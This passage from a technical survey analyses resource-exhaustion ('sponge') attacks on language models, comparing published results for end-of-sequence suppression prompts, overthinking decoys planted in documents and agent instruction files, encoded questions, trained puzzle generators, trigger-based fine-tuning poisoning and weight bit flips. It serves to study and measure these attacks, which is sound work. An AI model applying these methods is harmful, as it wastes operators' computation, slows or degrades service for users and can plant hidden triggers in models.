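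Of the other three models, two complete sentences and one writes code. Feng and colleagues report that one change to the input raised GPU time by a factor of 6.3 to 17.8 for the sentence-completion models and 4.5 to 7.4 for the code model. They also repeated the survey of limits with 20,543 text-generation models. About 14,300 stated a limit, ranging from 8 to 16,896 tokens, and 63 percent of these limits were above 300. If a developer doesn't set a limit, the Hugging Face software stops at 20 tokens, so the answers are too short rather than endless.

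Chen and colleagues got a result that is harder to accept when they ran T5 on a Samsung Galaxy S9+. Translating one sentence 300 times used less than 1 percent of the battery, but after they added one character to the sentence, 300 translations used 30 percent. The sentence has 29 words, so an ordinary translation probably needs at least 30 tokens. With output limited to 200 tokens, a longer translation can explain battery use rising by a factor of about 7, not 30. Perhaps the phone's battery reading was too coarse to measure the smaller amount accurately, or the ordinary translation ended early.

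### Pictures that lead to long descriptions

The same five researchers also attacked image-captioning systems (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2022). In *NICGSlowDown*, they reported that changes to a picture that a person would not notice could increase captioning time by up to 484 percent, making it 5.8 times as long. That is far more than the few percent that crafted pictures added to an image classifier's energy use, because a captioning system generates text in a loop that the attacker can prolong by altering the picture.

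Captioning systems of that generation could do little besides describe pictures, whereas vision-language models can take a picture together with a question and reply in text. *Verbose Images* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2024) attacks these more general models. *Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) classes it among the attacks that suppress the end-of-sequence token. Pictures are well suited to the search for inputs that do this, because pixels, unlike text tokens, can change by tiny amounts.

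### Lowering the probability of the end

A simple model shows what an attacker gains by making the end less likely. Suppose the end-of-sequence token has the same probability q at every step, and the output limit is B. The average output length is then

(1 − (1 − q)^B) / q

If a model has a probability q = 1/256 of stopping at each token, and outputs are capped at B = 4,096 tokens, the average output is 256 tokens. If an attack lowers q to 1/4,096, the average rises to about 2,590. Every output reaches the cap only if q falls to zero.

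In a real model, the probability of stopping is close to zero in the middle of a sentence and high after a complete answer. The attacker has to keep it low where the text would naturally end, or prevent the text from reaching such a point.

*Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything* (Geiping, Stein and colleagues, 2024) describes early attacks on large language models that searched for a string of tokens to add to the prompt. *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (Manu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that these attacks lengthened the output by suppressing the end-of-sequence token or by making the model repeat a string. The search method, greedy coordinate gradient, estimates which replacement tokens would most improve the objective at each position in the added string. It then tests a random selection of these replacements, keeps the best one and repeats the process.

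*An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on* (2024) describes an attack that lowers the score of the end-of-sequence token relative to the other tokens at every step of the output. The targeted models range in size from OPT-125M to LLaMA-30B and include chat models such as Vicuna. The resulting prompts are strings of unrelated words and word fragments, sometimes in several languages.

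Such an attack gets harder as the output grows. The system usually selects tokens partly at random, so the number of possible outputs rises exponentially with length. The search can lower the probability of stopping only on the few outputs it tries. Miao and colleagues argue that on a new output, one unexpected token can be enough to return the model to a normal answer.

Even a small chance of stopping at each step also makes a long output unlikely. If the end-of-sequence token has a probability of 0.1 percent at each step, 98 percent of outputs will end before they reach 4,096 tokens. To get half of them past that point, the attacker has to bring the probability down to 0.017 percent.

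Repetition may avoid part of this problem. Once a phrase has appeared many times in a row, the model is likely to repeat it again, so the attacker needs to control only the beginning of the output. Geiping and colleagues, for example, aimed for an output that repeats a two-word greeting 24 times. This target is short, but a model that falls into the pattern may continue it for thousands of tokens.

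Miao and colleagues tried this attack on R1-7b, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, using 100 school arithmetic problems and an output limit of 16,384 tokens. The average answer grew from 424 to 1,159 tokens, with a margin of error of 639. A margin that wide suggests that most answers stayed near their normal length and a few ran to the limit. About 5 such answers in 100 would produce both the average and the margin.

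In the same test, the Engorgio attack raised the average only to 569 tokens. This result is weak evidence of how well Engorgio works on its original targets, which did not include reasoning models, and it comes from researchers with a competing method.

### Searching with queries alone

Greedy coordinate gradient needs the model's parameters, but AutoDoS (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) constructs prompts automatically using only queries. Manu and colleagues say it greatly increased the response time of several models and consider it the work closest to their own.

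Their benchmark from December 2025 compares black-box attacks under uniform conditions. The attacker knows the tokeniser and sees the output, but has no access to probabilities or gradients. The first attack, EOGen, is a genetic search much like the one in the original sponge paper. It keeps a pool of 20 prompts, each made of 3 to 7 English word tokens, and scores every prompt by

L − 2ℓ − 5(B − i)

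where L is the length of the output, ℓ the length of the prompt, B the output limit and i the position of the end-of-sequence token. The last term applies only if the output contains that token, and it severely penalises an early end.

Manu and colleagues report output length divided by the model's context window, the amount of text it can nominally handle. That ratio doesn't compare the attack with ordinary use, so this table shows amplification factors, calculated by dividing their averages by the average for ordinary instructions. The output limit was four times the context window.

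| Prompts | Phi-3-mini | Llama-2-7B | DeepSeek-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by EOGen | 5.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Open requests for endless text | 3.6 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 3 to 7 random words | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Ordinary instructions | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Random words are again a useful control. On Phi-3-mini, the search found prompts that produced 2.7 times as much text as random words did. On the other two models, its prompts produced about as much text as random words. Manu and colleagues write that EOGen produced longer outputs than every baseline on all the models, but by their own averages, random words produced slightly longer outputs on DeepSeek-Coder.

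At least one of the models, DeepSeek-Coder, was a base model, trained to continue text but not to answer questions. A few disconnected words give such a model no task to complete, so it has no obvious place to stop. This may explain why random words worked so well.

The results change when the EOGen prompt follows an ordinary instruction, which is closer to the way people use a chatbot. Adding the prompt to the end of an instruction made the output 2.5 to 2.7 times as long on all three models. The effect was weaker than that of the prompt alone on Phi-3-mini, but stronger on the other two.

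The second attack, RL-GOAL, uses a small neural network that writes prefixes of up to 64 tokens. Manu and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning, rewarding it mainly for making Llama-2-7B produce long outputs. They then ran it 1,000 times against each of four models, with an output limit of 16,384 tokens. Since they trained it only on Llama-2-7B, the attacks on the other three models are transfer attacks. The factors and ceilings are calculated from the average lengths.

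| Model | Tokens without prefix | Tokens with RL-GOAL | Factor | Ceiling | Outputs that reached the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1,477 | 8,342 | 5.6 | 11.1 | 28.7% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 369 | 2,055 | 5.6 | 44.4 | 0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 2,687 | 11,061 | 4.1 | 6.1 | 46.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,671 | 3,113 | 1.9 | 9.8 | 0.3% |

Manu and colleagues call Llama-2-13B-chat comparatively robust because its outputs were short relative to its context window and never reached the limit. But it was as vulnerable as Llama-2-7B when measured by the amplification factor. Both measures are useful, because an operator who has planned for 369 tokens per answer will notice a rise to 2,055, while an attacker who wants to occupy a machine for as long as possible gets four times as much output from Llama-2-7B.

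Phi-3-mini had the longest outputs under attack but not the largest relative increase, because it already wrote 2,687 tokens without an attack. The average attacked output was about two thirds of the output limit, so a better attack could lengthen it by at most about 50 percent.

All these models are small and date from before 2025. Manu and colleagues did not test any with 30 billion parameters or more, and they point out that their prompts may look unnatural enough for an operator to detect.

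### Steering only the opening

Controlling thousands of output tokens is difficult, so *Chatter Attack* (Miao and colleagues, November 2026) targets only the start of the answer. It searches for a prefix that makes a reasoning model open with a short phrase of doubt, after which the model tends to keep reconsidering the problem. Miao and colleagues chose phrases to which the model assigned relatively high probability, because a phrase that fits its normal way of writing is easier to induce.

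The objective has three terms. The first rewards the model for opening with the chosen phrase. The second rewards strong attention to that phrase from tokens that follow words such as "wait" and "however", where a reasoning model often changes direction. In failed attacks, this attention was weaker late in the output. The third rewards uncertainty about the next token, which normally falls as the model settles on an answer.

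Most of the effect comes from the opening phrase. With only the first term, the average output on the arithmetic problems was 8,088 tokens, 19 times the ordinary length. Adding either of the other two terms raised it to between 9,300 and 9,500, and using all three raised it to 13,346.

Miao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the average length. In a simplified form, it is

p × (1 − (1 − q)^R) / q

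where p is the probability that the model opens with the phrase, q the highest probability of the end-of-sequence token at any later step, and R the number of tokens left before the limit. If p is 0.8, q is 1/10,000 and R is 16,384, the average is at least about 6,400 tokens. The proof is sound as far as it goes, but it assumes that attention to the opening phrase keeps q low. That assumption is plausible given the measurements, and the bound says nothing if it fails.

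The main experiments used a 20-token prefix and an output limit of 16,384 tokens. The table shows average output lengths for three reasoning models on school arithmetic (GSM8K) and harder mathematics (MATH-500). The fourth column shows the lengths with a hand-written instruction that asks for an exhaustive answer.

| Model | Problems | Ordinary | Exhaustive answer requested | Chatter Attack | Factor | Ceiling |
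|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7b | GSM8K | 424 | 884 | 13,346 | 31.5 | 38.7 |
| R1-7b | MATH-500 | 1,271 | 1,794 | 9,578 | 7.5 | 12.9 |
| QwQ-32b | GSM8K | 991 | 2,634 | 3,298 | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| QwQ-32b | MATH-500 | 3,007 | 3,688 | 5,303 | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | GSM8K | 253 | 1,055 | 1,980 | 7.8 | 64.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | MATH-500 | 390 | 937 | 1,893 | 4.9 | 42.0 |

The headline factor of 31.5 comes from the weakest of the three models on the easiest problems, and it is close to the maximum the token limit allowed. A limit of 4,096 tokens would have kept it below 10. On QwQ-32b and gpt-oss-20b, the attack stayed far below the maximum, so most of their outputs must have ended on their own.

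On R1-7b, the attack raised the time per answer from 4.7 to 105.4 seconds, a factor of 22. It also lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 92.5 to 16.4 percent. Miao and colleagues attribute such losses mainly to outputs that hit the limit before reaching a final answer. A service's operator might notice the drop in accuracy sooner than the extra computation.

Even with this method, randomness weakens the attacker's control. A setting called temperature determines how often the model picks a less probable token. At a temperature of 0.2, the attack on R1-7b produced 14,984 tokens on average, compared with 13,346 at the usual 0.6 and 8,356 at 1.0. At the higher settings, the model more often picked tokens that led it to an answer.

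A black-box version, Chatter-BPO, uses Bayesian optimisation. It builds a statistical model of how the objective depends on the prefix, then uses it to choose the next prefix to try. On R1-7b it reached 7,847 tokens on the arithmetic problems, 18.5 times the ordinary length, while a random search reached 1,532. But the objective still depends on the probabilities of particular output tokens, so an attacker needs a service that reveals them, or some substitute. This requires more access than the black-box setting in the benchmark by Manu and colleagues.

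Prefixes developed on the small models had a modest effect on larger ones. On the arithmetic problems, they multiplied the output length of DeepSeek-R1 by 1.2, which is within the margin of error, and that of OpenAI's o3 by 2.2. The results were stronger when Miao and colleagues ran the black-box search for a current model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters.

| Task | Ordinary tokens | Tokens under attack | Factor | Added tokens |
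|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 240 | 2,860 | 11.9 | 2,620 |
| Workplace tasks (GDPval) | 1,888 | 5,703 | 3.0 | 3,815 |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 3,267 | 10,577 | 3.2 | 7,310 |
| Tasks in a computer terminal (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 5,980 | 15,316 | 2.6 | 9,336 |

The largest factor comes with the fewest added tokens. An attacker could waste three and a half times as much computation with the terminal tasks, where the factor is only 2.6, as with the arithmetic problems, where it is 11.9. The last column is the relevant one for an operator who pays for the extra tokens.

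Because of its design, the method works less well on chat models that don't write out their reasoning, and it does not apply directly to diffusion language models, which don't generate text one token after another.

### Is a plain request for a long text a sponge example?

A one-line request for a 50,000-word novel can make a chatbot do a large amount of computation. The request requires no strange tokens, no search for an adversarial input and no flaw in the model.

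There is a fair case for calling a one-line request for a novel a sponge example. The definition compares an input with ordinary inputs of the same size, and few requests that short take as much energy and time to answer. The definition also requires that someone crafted the input to maximise energy use or latency, but a person can do that by hand. If the sender has no interest in the novel and only wants to keep the machine busy, the request fits the definition exactly.

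The case against counting every request that takes a lot of computation as an attack rests on the purpose of the service. A user who asks for a novel and gets one has received what the system is meant to provide, whereas a sponge example makes a translator produce text that nobody asked for and that is useless as a translation. If all such requests counted as attacks, the term would cover a large part of normal use, and measurements of "sponge examples" would no longer indicate a weakness in the model.

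The disagreement is about the baseline. Under Gu and colleagues' matching rules, the baseline for a novel request is other requests for novels, which gives a factor of about 1. But the same rules exclude any baseline chosen by output length, such as "requests for very long texts". The rules don't settle the case, because it is unclear whether writing a novel is a task or just another name for a long output.

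It seems best to use plain requests for long output as a control, as the first sponge experiments used random strings, and to credit a search only with the length it adds beyond them. On Phi-3-mini, open requests for endless text produced 3.6 times the ordinary length and the EOGen prompts produced 5.1 times, so the search added about 45 percent over the plain requests. On R1-7b, the optimised prefix produced 15 times as much text as the instruction to be exhaustive.

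This ignores the sender's intention, which is a real drawback because an attacker can send plain requests too. But an operator can't tell the intention from the prompt and has to plan for the computation either way. On QwQ-32b, the exhaustive answers to the arithmetic problems averaged 2,634 tokens and the Chatter Attack answers averaged 3,298. A computing budget too small for the Chatter Attack answers will probably be strained by the exhaustive ones as well.

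## Reasoning length: making a model think longer than the question needs

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it gives its answer. The tokens in these steps are called reasoning tokens, and each one takes a decode pass like any other token. The model's own output determines how long the reasoning continues. It may check a step, find a mistake and try another approach, so one question can take 100 reasoning tokens and another 20,000.

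*OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic don't show users the reasoning tokens, so the length of the visible answer is a poor guide to its cost. In one test, OpenAI's o1 answered questions about short passages with about 160 reasoning tokens and 30 answer tokens. Under attack, it produced 7,440 reasoning tokens and 40 answer tokens. The total number of tokens rose 39-fold, but a user would see only ten more.

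Even researchers can have trouble counting hidden tokens. In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 competition problems whose answers are whole numbers below 1,000. The model generated 9,591 tokens on average, but the researchers counted only 2,375 of them as reasoning. The written solutions are very unlikely to have used the other roughly 7,200 tokens, so the count probably covers only a summary of the reasoning.

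### Hard questions, ordinary overthinking and induced overthinking

Long reasoning is not necessarily wasteful, because a hard question needs many of the tokens a model spends on it. Across the ten models that Liu and colleagues tested, short factual questions took 1,158 tokens on average, while problems from the AIME, a US school mathematics competition, took 11,926. In ordinary overthinking, a model spends far more tokens than a harmless question needs. Overthinking is induced when someone has designed the input to cause it.

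Total length cannot separate the three, but a comparison of accuracy at different reasoning budgets could. A researcher would run the same question many times with increasing limits on reasoning and find the smallest limit at which accuracy stops improving. That gives the number of tokens needed, as in this invented example:

| Question | Tokens used | Tokens needed | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition problem | 12,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
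| Simple sum | 900 | 100 | 800 |
| The same sum with an attack added | 7,900 | 100 | 7,800 |

The model uses the most tokens on the competition problem, but most of them are necessary. On the simple sum, ordinary overthinking accounts for 800 tokens, and the attack adds another 7,000. Without also running the unaltered sum, the researcher would wrongly attribute all 7,800 to the attacker.

The test fails if a question has no correct answer, but one can instead check whether the model soon says so. *Inducing Overthink* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Fan and colleagues, who removed a necessary fact from each problem and found that reasoning models tended to repeat their reasoning instead of declining to answer.

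### OverThink: a decoy in the reading material

Kumar and colleagues leave the user's question unchanged and add an unrelated decoy problem to a web page or document that the model reads to answer the question. They released the first version of their paper in February 2025 and have since added newer models to it.

Kumar and colleagues first looked for problems that produce long reasoning. Sudoku puzzles took an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens across o1, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, compared with 8,923 for problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and 1,464 for questions on quantum physics. They suspect that the best decoys have many small steps that the model can check, because each failed check makes it try again. A problem that is too hard to check would prompt fewer retries. For most tests they chose Markov decision processes, in which the model has to calculate the long-term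 value of each of several states from the rewards and the probabilities of moving between them.

To improve a decoy, the attacker shows a language model a few earlier versions with their scores and asks for new ones. The score is the average logarithm of the number of reasoning tokens over several runs, which keeps one unusually long run from dominating. The decoy must also give the target model a plausible reason to solve it without discussing it in the answer. When the reason was unconvincing, the target model sometimes treated the decoy as suspicious and ignored it.

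The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens when the same general decoy is added to short Wikipedia passages (the SQuAD dataset) and to full articles (FreshQA).

| Model | Short passages | Factor | Full articles | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 160 → 7,440 | 46 | 570 → 7,150 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 160 → 6,120 | 39 | 450 → 5,820 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 220 → 4,450 | 20 | 550 → 3,190 | 6 |
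| GPT-5 | 150 → 2,940 | 20 | 560 → 3,610 | 6 |
| Claude 3.7 | 140 → 2,870 | 20 | 340 → 1,710 | 5 |
| Mistral | 260 → 3,490 | 13 | 1,050 → 3,600 | 3 |

The headline factor of 46 is high largely because the questions were easy. The decoy added about 7,300 tokens to o1's reasoning on short passages, 6,600 on full articles, and between 6,300 and 6,600 on three kinds of longer puzzle. o1 therefore does roughly the same amount of work to solve the decoy whatever the user asks, and the factor is highest when the user's own question needs the least reasoning.

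The models still answered the easy questions correctly, and none in the table lost more than one percentage point of accuracy on short passages. The evidence that accuracy holds up is weaker for harder tasks. Claude 3.7's accuracy on murder mysteries fell from 80 to 66 percent, although with about 50 stories a difference of that size could be chance.

Decoys written for a particular article worked better than the general one. They raised GPT-5's reasoning to 15,500 tokens, which Kumar and colleagues report as a factor of 27.7. That factor is based on the 560-token baseline in their text, but the baseline in their table is 640, which would make the factor 24.

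Decoys transferred unevenly between models. Those optimised on o1 made DeepSeek-R1's reasoning 12 times as long, a slightly larger increase than from decoys optimised on DeepSeek-R1 itself. Decoys optimised on o1-mini made o1's reasoning only 2.9 times as long, compared with 18.1 times for decoys optimised on o1.

Kumar and colleagues also tested coding agents, programs in which a model reads and writes files to complete a task. Decoys in instruction files raised reasoning tokens by a factor of 4.3 in OpenAI's Codex, 2.8 in Claude Code and 12.7 in OpenCode, and the resulting code still passed all its tests. (The abstract gives a maximum factor of 17 for agents.) Codex's total output rose from 2,657 to 9,929 tokens, largely because it wrote extra files to solve the decoys. Reasoning accounted for less than a tenth of that increase.

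### ExtendAttack: making the question hard to read

A model can sometimes ignore a decoy. In *ExtendAttack*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the OverThink decoy on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and it raised the output of OpenAI's o3 only from 757 to 787 tokens. Their own attack puts the extra work into the question. It replaces some characters with their numerical codes, written in unusual number bases, and adds a note explaining the encoding. For example, the letter "d" has the code 100, which is 1210 in base 4. The model has to convert each number back before it can read the whole question.

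| Task | o3, ordinary | o3, attacked | Factor | Added tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 757 | 1,928 | 2.5 | 1,171 | 97.6% → 98.2% |
| BigCodeBench (longer programs) | 1,526 | 3,088 | 2.0 | 1,562 | 61.3% → 65.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 7,407 | 11,041 | 1.5 | 3,634 | 86.7% → 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 10,469 | 12,619 | 1.2 | 2,150 | 90.0% → 83.3% |

The largest proportional increase added the fewest tokens. The losses on AIME are one and two problems out of 30, so they could easily be due to chance.

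Whether this counts as overthinking is debatable. If the model can't understand the question without decoding it, the attack has made an easy question laborious, and the extra tokens are necessary. When Zhu and colleagues left out the explanatory note, two open models seemed to guess the hidden characters from the surrounding text. QwQ-32B's output on BigCodeBench fell from 8,532 to 5,122 tokens, but its accuracy stayed at 62.7 percent. Qwen3-32B's output fell from 7,685 to 5,347 tokens, and its accuracy fell from 63.3 to 58.7 percent. QwQ-32B's decoding was therefore largely unnecessary, while Qwen3-32B may have benefited from some of its own.

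### ReasoningBomb: training a model to write puzzles

ReasoningBomb sends a short puzzle directly to the model. Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter model to write these puzzles. The natural reward would be the length of the target's response, but measuring it takes longer as the attack improves. In their test, the time per puzzle rose from 23 to 191 seconds.

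Liu and colleagues avoided this delay by predicting the length. A 32-billion-parameter model reads the puzzle in one forward pass, and a small network uses the resulting internal values to estimate how many reasoning tokens the model would produce. On puzzles not used in training, the estimates correctly identified the longer of two responses 71 percent of the time. They report that each estimate takes about 0.2 milliseconds. This probably covers only the small network, since their eight A100 GPUs would need about 4 milliseconds just to read the larger model's weights. Even with that reading time included, the prediction is thousands of times faster than waiting for a response.

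A second reward favours puzzles that differ from one another. Without it, the attacker model produced nearly the same puzzle every time.

Liu and colleagues trained separate versions for puzzles of up to 128, 256 and 512 tokens. Puzzles from the 256-token version led to the longest responses, averaging 18,759 tokens across ten models. The table compares these puzzles with ordinary factual questions and AIME problems.

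| Model | Factual questions | AIME problems | ReasoningBomb | Factor over factual questions | Factor over AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 791 | 18,136 | 21,538 | 27 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1,394 | 12,662 | 24,024 | 17 | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 401 | 9,591 | 24,701 | 62 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 1,232 | 2,222 | 6,783 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 781 | 11,534 | 21,646 | 28 | 1.9 |
| Kimi-K2 (not a reasoning model) | 48 | 3,325 | 2,688 | 56 | 0.8 |
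| Average of all ten | 1,158 | 11,926 | 18,759 | 16 | 1.6 |

The paper's summary figure of 6 to 7 times as many tokens as ordinary queries falls between the last two columns. It matches the average of two baselines: the factual questions and a set of trick questions that took 4,267 tokens.

In a further control, the same attacker model wrote such puzzles before any training, and they led to 12,201 tokens on average. When it wrote them in a mode without reasoning, the average was 13,904. Training improved on the higher of these averages by 35 percent. The instructions did not require the puzzles to be solvable, so it is also unclear from these results how much of the response was overthinking and how much was a reasonable attempt at a hard problem.

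### Why 286.7× is not an amplification factor

The most striking number in the abstract, 286.7×, is the ratio of tokens generated to tokens in the prompt. Prompts from the 128-token version averaged about 60 tokens and led to 17,096 tokens of output. An amplification factor would instead compare those 17,096 tokens with the output for comparable ordinary questions. That factor is about 15 when the factual questions are the baseline.

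Harmless questions also score highly on the output-to-prompt ratio. The factual questions reach 36× on average and 192× on one model, Nemotron-3, because they are short. Shortening a prompt raises the ratio even if the model does no extra work. The 256-token version of the attack generates more tokens than the 128-token version, but its ratio is only 103.7×.

Liu and colleagues take the ratio from attacks on computer networks, in which a small request makes a server send a large reply to the victim. They assume that the attacker has a subscription with a fixed price and a limit on the number of messages, so a 60-token message costs the attacker the same as a 600-token one. Prompt length would matter in the way request size does in a network attack if the attacker paid for every token sent. They also argue that the shortest effective prompt maximises the provider's cost, but their cost formula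 implies the opposite. It multiplies a fixed amount per token by the total number of prompt, reasoning and answer tokens, so if a short prompt and a long one both make the model generate up to the same limit, the long one costs the provider slightly more.

### A genetic search that breaks the logic of a problem

The attack that Wang and colleagues published in May 2026 uses a genetic algorithm, as the first sponge experiments did, but recombines statements instead of characters. It splits each mathematics problem into its premises and its final question, then swaps questions or premises between problems, deletes premises and adds unrelated ones. The resulting problems are readable but often make no sense. For example, a question about train times may follow a description of apple prices.

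| | Text search of 2020 | Search of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | Strings of a fixed number of characters | Sets of premises with a question |
| Crossover | Joins parts of two strings | Swaps a premise or the question |
| Mutation | Changes characters at random | Deletes or adds a premise |
| Score | Time, energy or estimated operations | Response tokens and words of hesitation |
| Pool and rounds | 1,000 strings, 1,000 rounds | 10 problems, 5 rounds |
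| Evaluations | About 1 million | About 60 |

Both searches keep the highest-scoring inputs, combine them and test the results, and neither needs the target's parameters. The later search can work with far fewer trials because it starts from problems that already make the model reason, and removing one premise can be enough to prolong that reasoning.

The score combines response length with the number of words that signal doubt or correction. Wang and colleagues report that this works better than scoring by length alone, but their results vary too much to establish that. When they developed problems on a smaller model and sent them to DeepSeek-R1, weighting the two parts equally produced shorter responses than using length alone on two of three datasets. With only ten problems in the pool, the results probably depend heavily on chance.

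The table shows average response lengths on MATH, a set of competition problems. The "missing premise" column is a control in which people removed a necessary fact by hand.

| Model | Ordinary | Missing premise | Evolved | Evolved ÷ ordinary | Evolved ÷ missing premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 355 | 4,323 | 8,817 | 24.8 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 3,618 | 7,184 | 13,007 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
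| o3 | 416 | 1,177 | 1,618 | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2,889 | 8,043 | 12,147 | 4.2 | 1.5 |

The headline factor of 26.1 compares DeepSeek-R1's longest evolved response, 12,206 tokens, with its longest ordinary one, 467. The averages give nearly the same factor, but the other three models have much lower factors. The baseline is also uncertain. On SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, one table in the paper gives DeepSeek-R1's ordinary average as 202 tokens and another gives 685, so the attack's factor there could be 18 or 5.

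Leaving out a premise accounts for much of the effect, and the search adds between 40 and 100 percent. The search adds much less when the problems are transferred to DeepSeek-R1. Problems that Wang and colleagues evolved on Qwen3-14B led to 2,475 tokens on that model, 3.6 times the ordinary length, but hand-made problems with a missing premise led to 2,319. An attacker without access to DeepSeek-R1 would therefore gain little from the search. Similarly, the sponge examples of 2020 did no better than random strings on unfamiliar translation models.

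### Other searches, and tests of rival attacks

ThinkTrap, a black-box attack from 2025, searches a continuous space instead of searching over words. Wang and colleagues explain that it represents prompts as points in that space, tries points in a simplified version of it and uses the target's responses to choose the next ones. The prompts it finds are hard to read. According to Liu and colleagues, each successful prompt also makes the next measurement slower, a problem their length predictor avoids.

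*Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) describes an attack that places text in a scene where a robot's vision-language model will read it. A genetic search looks for text that prolongs the model's reasoning. Certain words in the first 32 output tokens indicate a long response, so the search ranks candidates by those words and generates full responses for only the best few.

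Researchers tend to find rival attacks weak. When Liu and colleagues tested the OverThink decoy on DeepSeek-R1, the model produced only 1,067 tokens on average, though the decoy beat their own attack, ReasoningBomb, on GPT-5 and MiniMax-M2. Kumar and colleagues, who developed OverThink, report that ReasoningBomb raised o1's reasoning only from 920 to 1,100 tokens. ReasoningBomb's puzzles are meant to be the whole request, while OverThink's decoys are meant to accompany a real question, so each attack was probably weaker outside its intended setting.

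### Effort settings and reasoning budgets

Developers can influence the length of reasoning in two ways. An effort setting makes the model reason more or less, without fixing an exact number of tokens. A reasoning budget sets a maximum number. Kumar and colleagues tested OverThink at o1's three effort levels:

| Effort | Ordinary reasoning tokens | Under attack | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 350 | 4,940 | 14 |
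| Medium | 750 | 7,310 | 10 |
| High | 810 | 10,180 | 13 |

Attacked questions took half as many tokens at low effort as at high effort, but still six times as many as ordinary questions at high effort. The attack multiplies the token count most at low effort because that setting reduces ordinary reasoning even more than attacked reasoning.

Liu and colleagues used a reasoning budget of 32,000 tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and medium effort for GPT-5. They limited the open models to 32,768 output tokens. Nemotron-3 averaged 32,530 tokens on the 128-token puzzles, so a higher limit might have produced a larger factor. GPT-5 generated far fewer tokens than the other commercial models, which could be due to the effort setting or the model itself. Zhu and colleagues left o3 and o3-mini at their default settings.

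These results predate the effort settings and budgets of models released in the second half of 2026. The latest model for which Kumar and colleagues give a release date is Anthropic's Fable 5, from June 2026. Under attack, it used 3,900 reasoning tokens, 2.3 times as many as Claude 3.7. Because this ratio compares two attacked models, it shows that an attack now causes more work, but not that the amplification factor has risen. Changing o1's effort level alone doubled the number of reasoning tokens it used under attack, so a provider's choice of default level could matter as much as the difference between Claude 3.7 and Fable 5.

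## Other routes to the same cost: training data, weights, documents and tools

Most of the attacks so far work through the input, such as a picture, a prompt or, with OverThink, a web page that contains a decoy. An attacker can also increase the computation needed for inference by tampering with a model's training, its weights, or the documents and tools it uses. Gu and colleagues therefore distinguish an attack's mechanism, which increases the computation, from its route, which is how the attacker triggers that mechanism. They call these the bottleneck and the delivery channel. The mechanism determines which limits can contain the extra computation, and the route determines which defences could detect the attack.

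### A model that fails to stop

Engorgio uses a crafted prompt to keep a language model generating up to its output limit. An attacker can get the same result by changing the model.

One route is fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. In *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks against Large Language Models* (2024), Gao, Pang and colleagues added poisoned examples to the fine-tuning data. Each pairs an instruction containing a trigger, such as a particular phrase, with an answer that lacks the end-of-sequence token. The model learns to keep generating text when the trigger appears. In one version, the answers also follow patterns with no natural end, such as repetition or counting, while another version changes the training objective instead. According to Gu and colleagues, the attack always succeeded with less than 1 percent of the examples poisoned,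 and later safety training did not remove the effect.

An attacker can also alter the weights directly. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BitHydra*, looked for single bits that, when flipped, lower the score of the end-of-sequence token without changing other tokens' scores. They tested ten models with 1.5 to 16 billion parameters, limiting output to 2,048 tokens. After one to four bit flips, 90 to 100 percent of ordinary prompts produced answers that reached the limit.

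They also ran Engorgio on three models, so the prompt and weight routes can be compared directly. The table shows average output lengths in tokens and, in brackets, the share of outputs that reached the limit. The ceilings are calculated from the limit.

| Model | No attack | Engorgio prompts | Flipped bits | Ceiling on the factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 191 (0%) | 1,856 (89%) | 2,011 (98%) | 10.7 |
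| Samantha-7B | 243 (0%) | 1,149 (48%) | 1,944 (93%) | 8.4 |
| Vicuna-7B | 215 (0%) | 853 (10%) | 1,874 (90%) | 9.5 |

Flipped bits work more reliably than prompts, probably because they lower the end-of-sequence score directly, while a prompt can influence it only through the model's intermediate computations. But Gu and colleagues point out that a model with flipped bits still stops at an output limit that the serving software enforces. A limit of 512 tokens would keep the factor on Llama-2-7B below 2.7 whether the attacker used a prompt, a poisoned training set or a flipped bit.

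The routes differ more in whom they affect. An Engorgio prompt lengthens only the answer to the attacker's own request. Poisoned fine-tuning lengthens the answer to any request that contains the trigger, and flipped bits in the model's weights lengthen nearly every user's answers.

Flipping the right bits requires a lot of access. Yan and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the model's weights and can run programs on the same physical server. Such an attacker could flip the bits with Rowhammer, a hardware attack that disturbs bits in memory by rapidly accessing neighbouring rows. Fine-tuning, which might make different bits critical, did little to protect the model. On three fine-tuned models, 81 to 94 percent of outputs still reached the limit.

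### Sponge poisoning: training a network to produce fewer zeros

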